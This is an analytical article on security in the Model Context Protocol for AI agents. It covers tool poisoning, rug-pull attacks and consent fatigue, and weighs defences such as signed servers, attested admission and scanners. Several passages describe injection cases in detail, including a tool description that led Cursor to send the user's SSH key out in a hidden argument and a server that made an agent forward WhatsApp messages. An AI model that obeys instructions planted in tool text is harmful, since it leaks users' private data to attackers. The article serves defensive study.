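# Redesigning agent protocols for hostile open ecosystems: signing, isolation, information-flow tracking and capabilities

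## What agent protocols assume about servers and users

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching a mailbox, querying a database or running a command on someone's computer. Developers used to write separate code for every connection. In November 2024, the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that gives them a common message format, so any application built around a language model can use any tool that follows the format. The maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits when they released the current version in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

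Anyone can write and publish a tool, so a user can connect a private mailbox and a stranger's program to the same model. Most of MCP's security problems start with this combination.

### How a tool call works

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three roles. A tool server, or MCP server, is a program that offers callable functions, known as tools. The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a coding assistant; it runs the language model and decides which tool calls go ahead. Clients are small connectors inside the host, one for each server. The designers wanted servers to be "extremely easy to build", so they gave the host the hard jobs of asking for consent, enforcing security policy and keeping servers apart. A server should have access only to what the host passes to it, not to the whole conversation or the other servers.

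Suppose a user asks a chat program for the weather in New York. The host has already sent a `tools/list` request to a weather server, which replied with its tool definitions. A definition contains a name (`get_weather`), a plain-language description and a schema for the tool's arguments. The host copies the definitions and the user's question into the model's context, the text the model works from. The model picks `get_weather` and fills in the location. The host sends this to the server as a `tools/call` request, the server runs its code, and the host adds the answer to the context as more text. The model then replies to the user or picks another tool. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows all this to happen without the user naming a tool.

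So the publisher of a server writes part of the text the model uses to decide what to do. That text can change, since the protocol allows a server's list of tools to vary over time. A host can fetch the list again when its cached copy expires, which takes five minutes in the specification's example.

A local server is an ordinary process on the user's machine. The host starts it and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. Unless someone restricts it, the process has the same rights as the host, so it can read the user's files and open network connections. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* require a host with one-click installation to show the exact command it is about to run, but only recommend running that command in a sandbox. The protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of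 being run", and the maintainers' software kits do not try to defend the host against it.

A remote server runs on its publisher's machine, and the host reaches it over the web. The server cannot open the user's files by itself, but it receives every argument the model sends and can use any account the user has linked to it. Its publisher can also rewrite the server at any time without changing anything on the user's side.

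### What the specification leaves to others

User consent is the main safeguard in the Model Context Protocol. Under the July 2026 draft of the protocol's overview, a host must obtain the user's explicit consent before it exposes data to a server or invokes any tool. Users should understand what a tool does before they authorise it. The overview also classes tools as arbitrary code execution and warns implementers to distrust descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server. The host has to decide which servers to trust.

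These rules are weaker than they sound. The specification follows the internet standards convention that "must" is binding only in capital letters, and the consent principles use lower case. The rules on tools do use capitals, but they specify only that a human "SHOULD" be able to refuse a tool call, which allows exceptions. The maintainers also concede that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". This is because users give consent on a screen inside the host, and nothing in a `tools/call` request shows that a person saw anything, let alone understood it.

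Servers, by contrast, MUST validate their inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. But a host has no general way to check from outside that a server does so.

The protocol's remaining protection rests on two assumptions. The first is that servers describe their tools truthfully and continue to behave as described. The second is that users read consent prompts (dialogs asking them to approve a connection or a tool call) and refuse when they should. The specification doesn't state either assumption explicitly, and its warnings show that the maintainers know servers can describe their tools falsely. If both assumptions fail, however, little in the protocol itself stops an attacker.

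### A server that changes after approval

A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to get the model to follow them.

Tool definitions can carry such text too. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs named this tool poisoning in *MCP Security Notification* (2025) and demonstrated it with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description instructed the model to read the user's private SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other machines, and to pass the contents along in a spare argument called `sidenote`. Cursor, a popular coding assistant, did so. In a second test, Invariant Labs connected the adding tool alongside a trusted email server, and the tool's description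 claimed that all mail had to go to a particular address. Reading this description was enough to make the agent send the user's emails to the attacker through the trusted server; it did not need to call the adding tool.

Even a careful user may not catch a poisoned definition at installation, because a server can present a harmless one for approval and replace it afterwards, a trick often called a rug pull. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) for organisations adopting the protocol, describes a case that researchers built around WhatsApp. They connected a malicious server to a host that already had a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server offered a benign instruction at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. The agent then handed over WhatsApp messages without notifying the user.

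According to the NSA, a server that a user has accepted can often change its capabilities or its access to data without new approval. The current version of MCP forbids a server from changing its tool list as a side effect of other requests, and recommends that it notify hosts of changes. Both rules depend on the server's compliance, so a malicious server can ignore them.

### A user who approves without reading

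The best figures on consent prompts come from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code long asked users before running commands or changing files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic figure, discussed in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, was 93%. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve after enough clicks.

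A high approval rate is weak evidence on its own, since most commands are probably safe and deserve approval. Users' 39% rejection rate for Claude's plans is more informative. They can evidently push back when the question seems worth their time.

Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for what looked like a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

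These numbers warrant some caution because Anthropic published them to justify replacing the prompts with an automated classifier, and the testers were working on code that was not their own, with little to lose. The test also covered only shell commands in a single product, whereas MCP covers tools of every sort. Still, the 13.6% figure would need a very large correction before the prompts counted as a working safeguard. Behaviour outside the laboratory is consistent with this, since 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

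Even a user who reads a confirmation dialog carefully can approve a theft if the dialog omits what is being sent. When Invariant Labs attacked Cursor, the program asked the user to confirm the tool call, but the dialog left out the full arguments, so the stolen key never appeared on the screen.

Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did, but still let about one in nine through. It classifies actions by whether they look dangerous and doesn't limit what they can reach.

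### Borrowed power and the lethal trifecta

In the WhatsApp case, the trusted server worked as intended and the agent was authorized to read the messages. Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, meaning one that is tricked into using its legitimate power on someone else's behalf. The MCP documentation uses the term for a narrower problem, in which an attacker exploits a user's earlier consent to gain access through a proxy server. The software developer Simon Willison applied the term to language models in April 2025, arguing that they are extremely vulnerable to such attacks because they will trust any sufficiently convincing text.

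The deputy is so useful to an attacker because it has ambient authority, the power a program gets simply from the account it runs under. A local server that needs one folder can usually read the whole home directory. Linked accounts have the same problem. The NSA describes how users of the MCP server for GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, gave its tools blanket access to act for them. The tools could then read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones, though no user had meant to allow this.

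Willison also picked out the mixture of conditions that makes data theft possible, which later became known as the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with private data and an outgoing channel is fairly safe from outsiders for as long as no outsider can get text in front of it. An agent that reads hostile web pages all day has little to leak if it holds no secrets. Put all three together and one injected instruction can carry the data away. (Removing one of them prevents the leak but not every kind of damage, since a hijacked agent may still delete files.)

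MCP makes it easy to assemble the trifecta by accident. In March 2026, MCP's maintainers pointed out that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on the whole session rather than on any single server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This is a problem for consent prompts, which show the user one server or one call at a time. A user could carefully examine a mail server, a web reader and a messaging tool, find each reasonable, and still end up with the trifecta by using them together.

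### The adversary to design for

The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, lists almost forty MCP threats in twelve categories, but a simpler threat model is enough for judging a redesign. Anyone, including the attacker, can publish a server. Some of the data that reaches the model is hostile, even when it comes through an honest server, because honest servers fetch emails and web pages that strangers wrote. The model can be misled. The host and the operating system are trusted, and the user is well-meaning but in a hurry. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, distinguish attacks from harm that a model causes through its own mistakes. The concern here is attacks, although some defences, especially isolation, also limit the damage from mistakes.

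The claim that models can be misled needs more care than it did a year or two ago. For Anthropic's August 2026 report, the testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the classifier switched on, and without it the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded with its own automatic reviewer and 19.03% with full access. These low rates for the best models weaken any argument that treats injection as certain to work. But the testers had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and a real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works on the target. An open protocol also has to serve hosts that run much weaker models.

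The NSA's May 2026 guidance on the previous version of MCP starts from similar assumptions. It advises organisations to treat every tool output as untrusted input to the next step, confine each tool with the operating system's security features, and send outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy. It also suggests adding signatures and expiry times to messages, and running servers locally where private data is involved. Whoever deploys the protocol has to do all of this. The NSA considers MCP's security "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

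Redesign proposals try to move such measures into the protocol or the host, and they differ in which assumptions they drop. Signatures and checks before connection remove the need to assume that a server is what its name suggests and still offers the tools the user accepted, a question within the remit of the Model Context Protocol project's Security Interest Group. Scanning and certification reduce reliance on the publisher's description. Isolation allows for the possibility that a server passes every check and is still malicious. Information-flow control labels data and blocks forbidden transfers, so it doesn't assume that tool results are harmless or that the model won't send secrets to the wrong recipient. Capabilities give a program access only to particular resources, such as one folder or mailbox, so protecting everything else doesn't depend on a user reading dialogs carefully. Designs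 that borrow from web browsers assume neither trustworthy servers nor attentive users, since browsers routinely run code from mutually hostile sites for people who don't read it.

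## Signing servers and checking them before connection

A host can first defend itself before it connects to a server, by requiring cryptographic evidence and refusing to connect if the evidence is missing or invalid. This decision is called admission. The evidence is usually a digital signature, which a publisher computes from some data with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly that data.

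It is easy to read too much into a valid signature, because it may answer any of four different questions:

- Who published this server? The publisher signs a statement, or a certifier who has checked the publisher's identity does.
- Has it changed since the user accepted it? The host stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the tool definitions and compares it with the hash of what the server offers now.
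- Does the program come from the source code on display? The service that compiled the program signs a build record linking the two.
- Is that program the one now running? A host can check a local file before starting it. For a remote server, the evidence has to come from the server's hardware.

MCP requires none of this. Its remote connections use TLS, the encryption behind https addresses, which shows that the host reached the address it asked for. But an attacker can get a valid certificate for a domain they own.

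### Attested admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a check that a host can run on top of MCP without changing the protocol's messages. The check begins with a short JSON document that the server publishes at a fixed address on its own site, `/.well-known/enclawed-clearance.json`. The document gives the server's identity, publisher, version and clearance, which is the most sensitive class of data the server may handle. By default there are six clearance levels, of which PUBLIC and INTERNAL are the lowest.

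Someone the host trusts signs this document offline using Ed25519, a common signature scheme. A signature covers exact bytes, but the same JSON data can be written with different field order or spacing, so the signer and the host each convert the document to one canonical form first. This form sorts field names and list entries and omits the signature.

Before the first tool call, the host fetches the document and looks for the signer's key in its trust root, the set of keys it accepts as authorities. The organisation running the host chooses these keys, and in the strict edition the software locks the set at start-up so nothing can add a key later. Each key has a list of the levels its holder may certify. The host rejects the document if the key is unknown, has expired or isn't approved for the level claimed. If the key passes these checks, the host verifies the signature. A signer approved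 up to INTERNAL therefore can't promote a server to RESTRICTED, even with a valid signature. The host also checks that the server's level is at least the level the connection requires.

In the last check, the host compares the address it connected to with a list of permitted host names in the signed document. This is meant to stop an attacker from using a copy of a genuine document, which anyone can download, on a hostile server. The attacker can't edit the list without invalidating the signature. The signer can leave out the list, but a copied document without one passes every check. Metere then relies on the host and server authenticating each other through TLS.

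Passing all these checks admits the server but doesn't permit calls to any of its tools. For each server, the host keeps its own list of permitted tool names, regardless of which tools the server advertises, and checks every requested name against it before sending anything over the network. If the host has no entry for an address, it won't make calls there.

None of the signed fields describes the tools, so the design establishes who vouches for a server but not whether the server has changed. Metere acknowledges this and leaves detecting changes to a separate monitor, which would record each tool definition when it first appears and watch for later edits. But the paper goes too far in treating the signer's key as a guarantee that the admitted party also produces the later tool definitions, because the signer signs only one document, offline, and the definitions are unsigned. The allowlist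 contains only tool names, so a server could add hostile instructions to a permitted tool's description and the host would still allow calls to it.

### The Gmail case

Metere built the system to let an agent use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without giving it every tool they offer. Google publishes no clearance document for its Gmail server, so the host has nothing to verify. Metere works around this with a bridge, a signed extension on the host's side that registers Google's address at the INTERNAL level and a short list of tools such as `list_labels`, `search_threads` and `create_draft`. The host skips the document check for this bridge and records the admission in a log. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one so that later tampering can be detected.

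If an email contains an injected instruction and the model tries to call a tool named `delete_everything`, the host blocks the call before any request reaches Google, even if Google's server offers that tool.

If a server has neither a document nor a bridge, the strict edition of the software refuses the connection, while the open edition returns a warning but lets the host connect.

The Gmail case supports tool allowlists more than it supports attestation. The only signature is on the bridge, and it proves that someone approved the bridge but doesn't show that Google vouched for anything. An organisation could get most of this protection from an unsigned allowlist in its own configuration file. An allowlist doesn't stop every misuse of the mailbox, however, because a hijacked agent can still call `search_threads` and pass the results to a different server.

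### What the tests showed

Metere's company, Enclawed LLC, ships the system and ran the tests. All 48 tests in the main suite passed. In these tests, the host rejected all 31 disguised tool names, which used tricks such as look-alike letters and invisible characters, and all 12 invalid documents. In a larger campaign, a small language model, Llama 3.2, generated 27,025 distinct tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and none of these attacks succeeded. Metere also ran the system against Google's live Gmail server, where it allowed a permitted tool and blocked another.

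The large number of attempts adds little evidence, because the host accepts only names that exactly match its list, so nearly any other string will fail, and the model had no private key to produce a valid signature. Metere likewise notes that the guarantee does not depend on how clever the model is. Such a campaign can find mistakes in the code, and this one found that an earlier version of the verifier did not tie documents to host names. That check has since been added. No test covered the harder cases of a stolen signing key or an admitted server that turns hostile.

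### Signing tools, registering participants and signing messages

Signing tool definitions is a more direct way to catch changes made after approval. In *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), each provider signs a tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions. The host verifies the signature before showing the tool to the user or the model, and it stores a hash of whatever the user approves. It asks for approval again if there is a new version or if the content of an old version changes. The permissions can map to scopes in OAuth, the standard for linking people's accounts to an application. A scope is a named permission, such as reading a calendar.

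ETDI would have caught the changed instruction in the WhatsApp attack. It would then have asked the user to approve the new text, which is a weak safeguard because people rarely refuse. It also has trouble with Bhatt and colleagues' own example of a wallpaper tool whose provider quietly adds code that scans the user's documents and uploads financial files. To detect such hidden changes, they suggest including a hash of the tool's interface in the signed definition. But the provider can add the scan without altering the interface, so the hash stays the same and no prompt appears.

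*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and requires every participant to register. Users, agents, tool servers, models and datasets each receive a 32-character identity code and a digital credential from a Trusted Component Registry. Both ends of a connection prove their identity by signing fresh challenges. To register an agent, its developer must submit hashes of its code, fingerprints of its dependencies and a description of its limits, and must update the entry when these change significantly. Such demanding registration may be acceptable for a hospital or a bank, but in an open ecosystem it makes whoever runs the registry a gatekeeper. The paper supports its design with worked examples and a mapping of threats to controls.

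The third approach signs the traffic. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that each agent or server carry a "passport", a credential that ties its public key to one web origin (the scheme, host and port in its address). The sender signs every message and adds the time and a random number. The receiver rejects any message that is more than about five minutes old or reuses a random number, so an attacker can't record a valid message and send it again. TLS protects a message only as far as the end of the connection, which is often a company's gateway rather than the server. The signatures stay with the message beyond that point and leave a record of who sent what.

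MCPS covers tool definitions too. The author signs them, and the host stores a hash the first time it sees one. If the hash later changes, the host alerts the user or rejects the tool, depending on the trust level:

| Level | What the host requires |
|---|---|
| L0 | No verification, as in MCP today |
| L1 | Signed messages and a passport from any trust authority |
| L2 | A passport from an authority the host already trusts |
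| L3 | Also signed tool definitions, and proof that the passport holder controls its web address |
| L4 | Also mutual authentication, live revocation checks and a security audit by the authority |

Under another rule in the draft, hosts treat a passport as L0 unless it leads back to an authority they trust, which leaves L1 with almost no purpose. According to the abstract, signatures cover the full tool object, but they actually cover only the name, description, input schema and author's address. A server could change the annotation that marks a tool as read-only without changing the hash.

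Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google launched in 2025 for delegating work between agents, has its own signature format. Each agent publishes an agent card, a JSON file that lists its skills, its network address and the authentication it expects. The publisher can attach one or more signatures so that a reader can detect tampering and check who issued the card. Signing is optional, and the reader has to decide which keys to trust. A signature doesn't verify the card's claims, so an agent that chooses a partner by its listed skills still has to trust the publisher's description of them.

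### Where the proposals stand

None of these designs is part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Attested admission is the closest, and has been proposed as SEP-2809 in the project's formal process for changes. MCP's *Security Charter* listed it as a draft in June 2026, alongside an open question about how hosts should treat tools that change after approval. MCP's index of proposals has entries dated as late as October, but SEP-2809 is not among them.

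The proposal's main obstacle is probably finding a sponsor. Under the Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal needs a working prototype, which Metere has, and the backing of a working group. The security group is an interest group, so it can discuss SEP-2809 but would have to set up a working group to sponsor it. A proposal that finds no sponsor within 180 days becomes dormant, though its author can revive it. For SEP-2809, that period ended around the end of November 2026.

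Metere argues for a standard on the grounds that attestation is only useful if hosts agree on a format. Server operators won't publish a separate document for each vendor's format, and public servers publish none today because there is no standard to follow. This argument is persuasive, but the proposal lets each deployment decide whose keys belong in the trust root. Two hosts could therefore follow the same standard and still disagree about every server because they trust different signers.

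MCPS is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises internet protocols. Sharif submitted the first version in March 2026 and the second in August. The second version expires in February 2027 unless another replaces it. MCPS remains an individual's proposal that the IETF has not endorsed.

MCPS also doesn't fit the current version of MCP. In its design, host and server agree on a trust level during MCP's opening `initialize` handshake and then sign a record of that exchange, so that an attacker can't remove the security options unnoticed. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 changelog lists this handshake as removed, yet the August draft of MCPS still depends on it. The message signatures could carry over to the new version, but Sharif would have to redesign the negotiation and its protection against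 downgrades. Attested admission is less affected, because delivering its document inside the handshake was optional and a host can still fetch the document from a fixed web address. The same MCP release introduced a `server/discover` request (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which might replace the handshake in both cases.

### Proving what a remote server runs

A signature on a package doesn't prove what code a remote server runs. The publisher can post clean source code, sign it, have a public service build it, and then run a different program on a server the user can't inspect.

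Some processors can supply the missing evidence because they contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area designed to stop the machine's administrator from reading or altering its contents. When a program loads there, the processor computes a hash of it and can then sign a report containing the hash, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The host checks the signature against the manufacturer's published keys and compares the hash with the one it expects. This comparison is useful only if an independent party can build the program from its source and get the same hash.

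In the open-source project listed in Glama's *attestable-mcp-server* entry, a tool server sends a certificate during the TLS handshake to show that its running code matches the version built on GitHub's public build service. A user can rebuild the code to confirm the match.

The evidence should be part of the handshake because an attacker could otherwise obtain a genuine report from an honest machine and present it over a connection that ends at a hostile one. Standards for binding the evidence to the connection are still in progress. The IETF's *SEAT* working group discussed this binding in November 2025, according to its minutes, and received an offer to contribute a use case on AI agents. The trusted code of these agents changes often, which makes it harder for a host to know which hash to expect.

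*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes a different arrangement, called cMCP. It puts a gateway between the agent and its tools and runs it inside the protected area. The gateway checks each call against a written policy, whose fingerprint goes into the hardware report, and produces a signed record of the decision. An outside auditor can then verify which calls the agent made and which rules applied, without relying on the operator's logs. The hardware report does not yet cover the tool server, so the auditor can confirm that a call followed the policy but not what the server did with the data.

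The trustworthiness of these attestation reports also depends on the hardware. An IETF draft on attestation security assumes an adversary who may have full administrative rights or physical control over the machine, but current chips do not reliably withstand physical attacks. Siddique cites TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems. An attacker with such a key can forge reports.

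This is a serious weakness in an open tool ecosystem, because the publisher, who may be malicious, often owns the server and so has the physical access the attack needs. Attestation is more convincing when the publisher rents the machine from a large cloud company and can't easily get at the hardware. However, the host then has to trust the cloud company as well as the chipmaker.

### Stolen keys and bad code with good signatures

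The damage a stolen key can do depends on the design and on whose key it is. Under ETDI, a thief with a tool provider's key can sign a poisoned update, and the only remaining safeguard is another consent prompt. Under MCPS, a thief with a trust authority's key can issue passports for any server, which Sharif calls catastrophic. Attested admission limits the damage better, because the thief can vouch for servers only up to the stolen key's approved level, and the host still won't call any address its operator hasn't registered. The thief therefore also needs to take over a registered server or persuade the operator to add a new one.

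Attested admission has no good way to notify hosts that a signing key has been stolen and should no longer be accepted. Signing keys can have an expiry date, but the documents don't expire and there is no revocation channel; Metere lists both as future work. Locking the trust root makes the problem slightly worse, because in the strict edition an operator who learns of a theft can't remove the key until the software restarts.

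MCPS does more to handle revocation. A trust authority publishes a signed list of revoked passports or answers queries about individual ones. Hosts must get the address for these checks from the authority, since a malicious server could otherwise direct them to a fake service that approves every passport. At L4, a host that can't reach the authority must reject the passport once the cached answer expires, by default after five minutes. An outage at the authority would therefore cut off legitimate servers too, and an attacker could cause the same disruption by blocking access to the authority. Below L4, hosts skip revocation checks unless an operator turns them on.

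Replacing a compromised key is also awkward. Under MCPS, the owner requests a new passport and includes a hash of the old public key. Anyone can compute that hash, and a thief who has the old private key can send an equally convincing request, so the authority has to identify the real owner by some other means, such as checking who controls the web address. SMCP makes this simpler because the registry can lock a compromised account centrally, though that again depends on the registry's operator. In any design, revocation only prevents future use of the key and can't recover data that a server has already taken.

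An attacker doesn't need to steal a signing key if an honest publisher builds a server with a compromised library. The publisher signs the server in good faith, the build record correctly links it to its source, and a hardware report correctly identifies the running program, including the malicious library. Once someone discovers the problem, these records still help operators work out which versions contain the library and which machines are running them.

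Some publishers are also malicious. The attacker behind a poisoned addition tool could sign its description, keep it unchanged for years and pass every check for tampering. An audit or a strict choice of signers might keep the attacker out, but that protection comes from the auditor's or signer's judgement. Sharif's draft warns implementers not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe.

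Signing messages does not make their content safe, even when the server is honest. If a mail server delivers an email containing an injected instruction, the server's signature proves only that the text came from that server and that nobody altered it on the way, so the model still receives the instruction.

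## Scanning and certifying published tool servers

A signature shows who vouched for a server, but someone still has to examine the server before vouching for it. Public catalogues list tens of thousands of servers, so automated scanners do most of this work. These programs inspect a server and report anything that looks dangerous.

Scanners look for two problems. A vulnerable server comes from an honest publisher but contains a programming mistake that an outsider can exploit, such as pasting a file name straight into a shell command. A malicious server does harm because its publisher wants it to. Vulnerabilities are usually easier to find, since they follow known patterns and nobody has tried to hide them. Most published accuracy figures are for vulnerabilities, so they are a poor guide to how well a scanner detects malicious servers.

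### Four ways to examine a server

The simplest scanners search tool definitions for suspicious wording, such as an instruction to read a key file. This is fast and doesn't require the server's code. But honest tool descriptions also give instructions to a model, so these scanners can flag harmless text. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, ran pattern rules over 433 tools on 33 servers and checked all 27 resulting alerts. Six were genuine concerns, and most of the others pointed to ordinary usage instructions or to things the tool was designed to do. Pattern matching also misses attacks whose wording the rules don't cover, and anything hidden in the code.

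SpiderRating's *We scanned 15,000 MCP servers. Here's where our scanner breaks down* reports a related problem with rules that search code. On security-themed servers, 55.5% of the checked findings were false positives, about twice the rate elsewhere. This is unsurprising, because tools for testing defences contain code that looks like an attack.

Static analysis reads a program without running it. The usual method, taint tracking, marks every value an outsider can influence and follows it through the program's variables and function calls. The analyser raises an alert if a marked value reaches a dangerous operation without an adequate check.

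General-purpose analysers do badly on MCP servers because they often miss where outside data enters. MCP developers register their tools in many different styles, and some route every call through one generic handler. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes MCP-BiFlow, an analyser that works out these entry points first. It also tracks data in the other direction, from web pages and other outside sources into the results a model will read. MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known flaws, while four existing analysers found between 1 and 11. But it assumes the server's developer is honest, and it doesn't look for poisoned tool definitions.

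A language model can also read the source code much as a human reviewer would, without a separate rule for each kind of flaw, but it reports many problems that aren't real. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro used an agent based on Google's Gemini to examine more than 19,000 online code repositories. The agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and more than 15,000 remained after the same model was told to remove its mistakes. An agent based on a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then checked a random sample of 2,287 of these and kept 438, of which human reviewers confirmed 93.

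So only about 4% of the sampled alerts were confirmed as real flaws. More than half of the 438 failed because the agent had ignored the surrounding context. For example, it warned that an attacker could write to a database through a server that already let its users write to that database. The true share may be higher, because nobody checked the 1,849 alerts that Claude rejected. Oliveira and Fiser's headline estimate of about 770 vulnerabilities is less reliable, since they multiplied a share of alerts by a number of repositories. Multiplying that share by the 15,000 alerts instead gives roughly 610.

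Static analysis and model review both depend on the published source matching the program people run. A build record can confirm this, but few servers have one. The developer Tim Schipper runs MCP Observatory, a site that indexes and grades servers. According to his *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (2026), only 2,122 of the 74,101 servers in the index on 6 September 2026 had a signed build record. The main reason is that only 5,143 publish a package on npm or PyPI, the standard catalogues for JavaScript and Python. The rest are repositories that users copy and run themselves.

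Running the server and probing it avoids this problem. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 live servers on the public internet and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. In one test, Padilla asked a server to fetch an internal address where Amazon's cloud keeps machine credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, which suggested that the server had tried to reach the address.

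However, testing reveals only the behaviour that the tests trigger. A malicious server can behave well during testing and attack later, as the one in the WhatsApp case did. Testing a local server also means running untrusted code, so the scanner itself needs protection.

### How often scanners are right

Chen, An and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of scanners so far in *Rethinking MCP Security*. They first had to get servers running, because many published repositories don't start as they are. They used a group of AI agents to work out what software each repository needed, try to start it, and repair whatever failed. The resulting collection, MCPZoo, has 64,611 unique servers, more than 37,000 of which researchers can run and test.

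Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. When Chen and colleagues checked a sample of alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and different scanners gave inconsistent results. Even if every alert had been correct, a warning on nearly every server wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

Schipper's scanner, by contrast, puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. The results differ partly because the scanners count different things as risks. Schipper also complains that scanner dashboards show the same green mark for a server with no findings and a server whose code nobody has read. MCP Observatory labels servers with unread code "insufficient evidence", and 1,944 servers had that label in September.

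Scanners do worse against deliberately malicious servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two popular scanners on 120 servers built to be malicious, ten for each of twelve types of attack. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, which mainly examines tool descriptions and the flow of information between tools, caught 4 of the 120. All four had poisoned tool descriptions, so even in the category closest to its purpose it caught at most four of the ten servers. It also had to launch each server, so any malicious start-up code ran before the scan finished.

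AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent, did much better. It uses a language model to read the code and configuration, and it caught 63 of 110 servers across eleven of the categories, including all ten with malicious start-up code. But it caught only four of the ten servers with poisoned tool descriptions and none of the servers whose own names and descriptions were deceptive. Zhao and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o, which is now well out of date, so a current model might do better.

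A scanner can cut false alarms by proving that a flaw is exploitable before reporting it. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that starts with taint tracking and links each suspicious path to a particular tool. A language model then writes a request that might lead an agent to call that tool with a harmful argument. VIPER-MCP runs the request against a monitored copy of the server, records how far the argument got, and revises the request. It reports a vulnerability only if the attack has a visible effect.

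VIPER-MCP found and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities in a scan of 39,884 repositories. Sun and colleagues also compared it with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that experts had judged free of the relevant flaws. One was McpSafetyScanner, an early design from *MCP Safety Audit* (2025) in which AI agents probe a server and write a report. The other, from Cisco, uses a language model to judge the tool descriptions.

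| Scanner | False alarms (130 clean servers) | Missed (130 vulnerable servers) |
|---|---|---|
| McpSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |
| Cisco AI Defense | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |
| VIPER-MCP | 0 | 10 (7.7%) |

The other two scanners raised false alarms mainly because they treated powerful tools as dangerous. They missed real flaws because they didn't follow data through the code.

The comparison probably overstates how well VIPER-MCP detects vulnerabilities. Of the vulnerable servers, 63 came from earlier public records. The other 67 are probably VIPER-MCP's own discoveries, since exactly 67 of those had received official vulnerability identifiers. If so, all ten misses may fall among the 63 independent cases, a miss rate of about 16%. That would still be far better than the alternatives.

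MCP-BiFlow relies on people to confirm its findings. It produced 549 groups of suspicious paths from 15,452 repositories, and reviewers confirmed 118 vulnerabilities in 87 servers. The most common reason for rejecting a candidate in the first round was that an outsider couldn't really control the address the server would contact.

Confirmation makes an alert much more credible, but it works only for flaws with a clear test of success. VIPER-MCP covers three classes of flaw and excludes tools that are meant to be powerful. A malicious publisher can do harm without a programming mistake by offering a useful tool that also copies the user's files.

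### False alarms when attackers are rare

Even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if very few servers are malicious. Suppose a registry lists 10,000 servers, 10 of them malicious, and a scanner catches 60% of the malicious servers but wrongly flags 25% of the harmless ones.

All three inputs are assumptions. Nobody knows how many servers are malicious. As a rough indication, Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, screened listings from four registries with about 52,500 entries and found suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions on 18 servers. Descriptions are only one place to hide an attack, however. The 60% figure is close to AI-Infra-Guard's result, and the 25% figure is close to the false-alarm rate of Cisco's scanner, although that test concerned vulnerabilities.

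The scanner flags 6 of the 10 malicious servers and about 2,498 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only 6 of the 2,504 flagged servers are malicious, or about 1 in 400. In general, if *p* is the share of servers that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the malicious share of flagged servers is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Changing the assumptions one at a time, with the detection rate fixed at 60%, gives these results:

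| Malicious servers | False-alarm rate | Servers flagged | Flagged servers that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 10,000 | 25% | about 2,504 | 0.24% |
| 100 in 10,000 | 25% | 2,535 | 2.4% |
| 10 in 10,000 | 1% | about 106 | 5.7% |
| 10 in 10,000 | 0.06% | about 12 | 50% |

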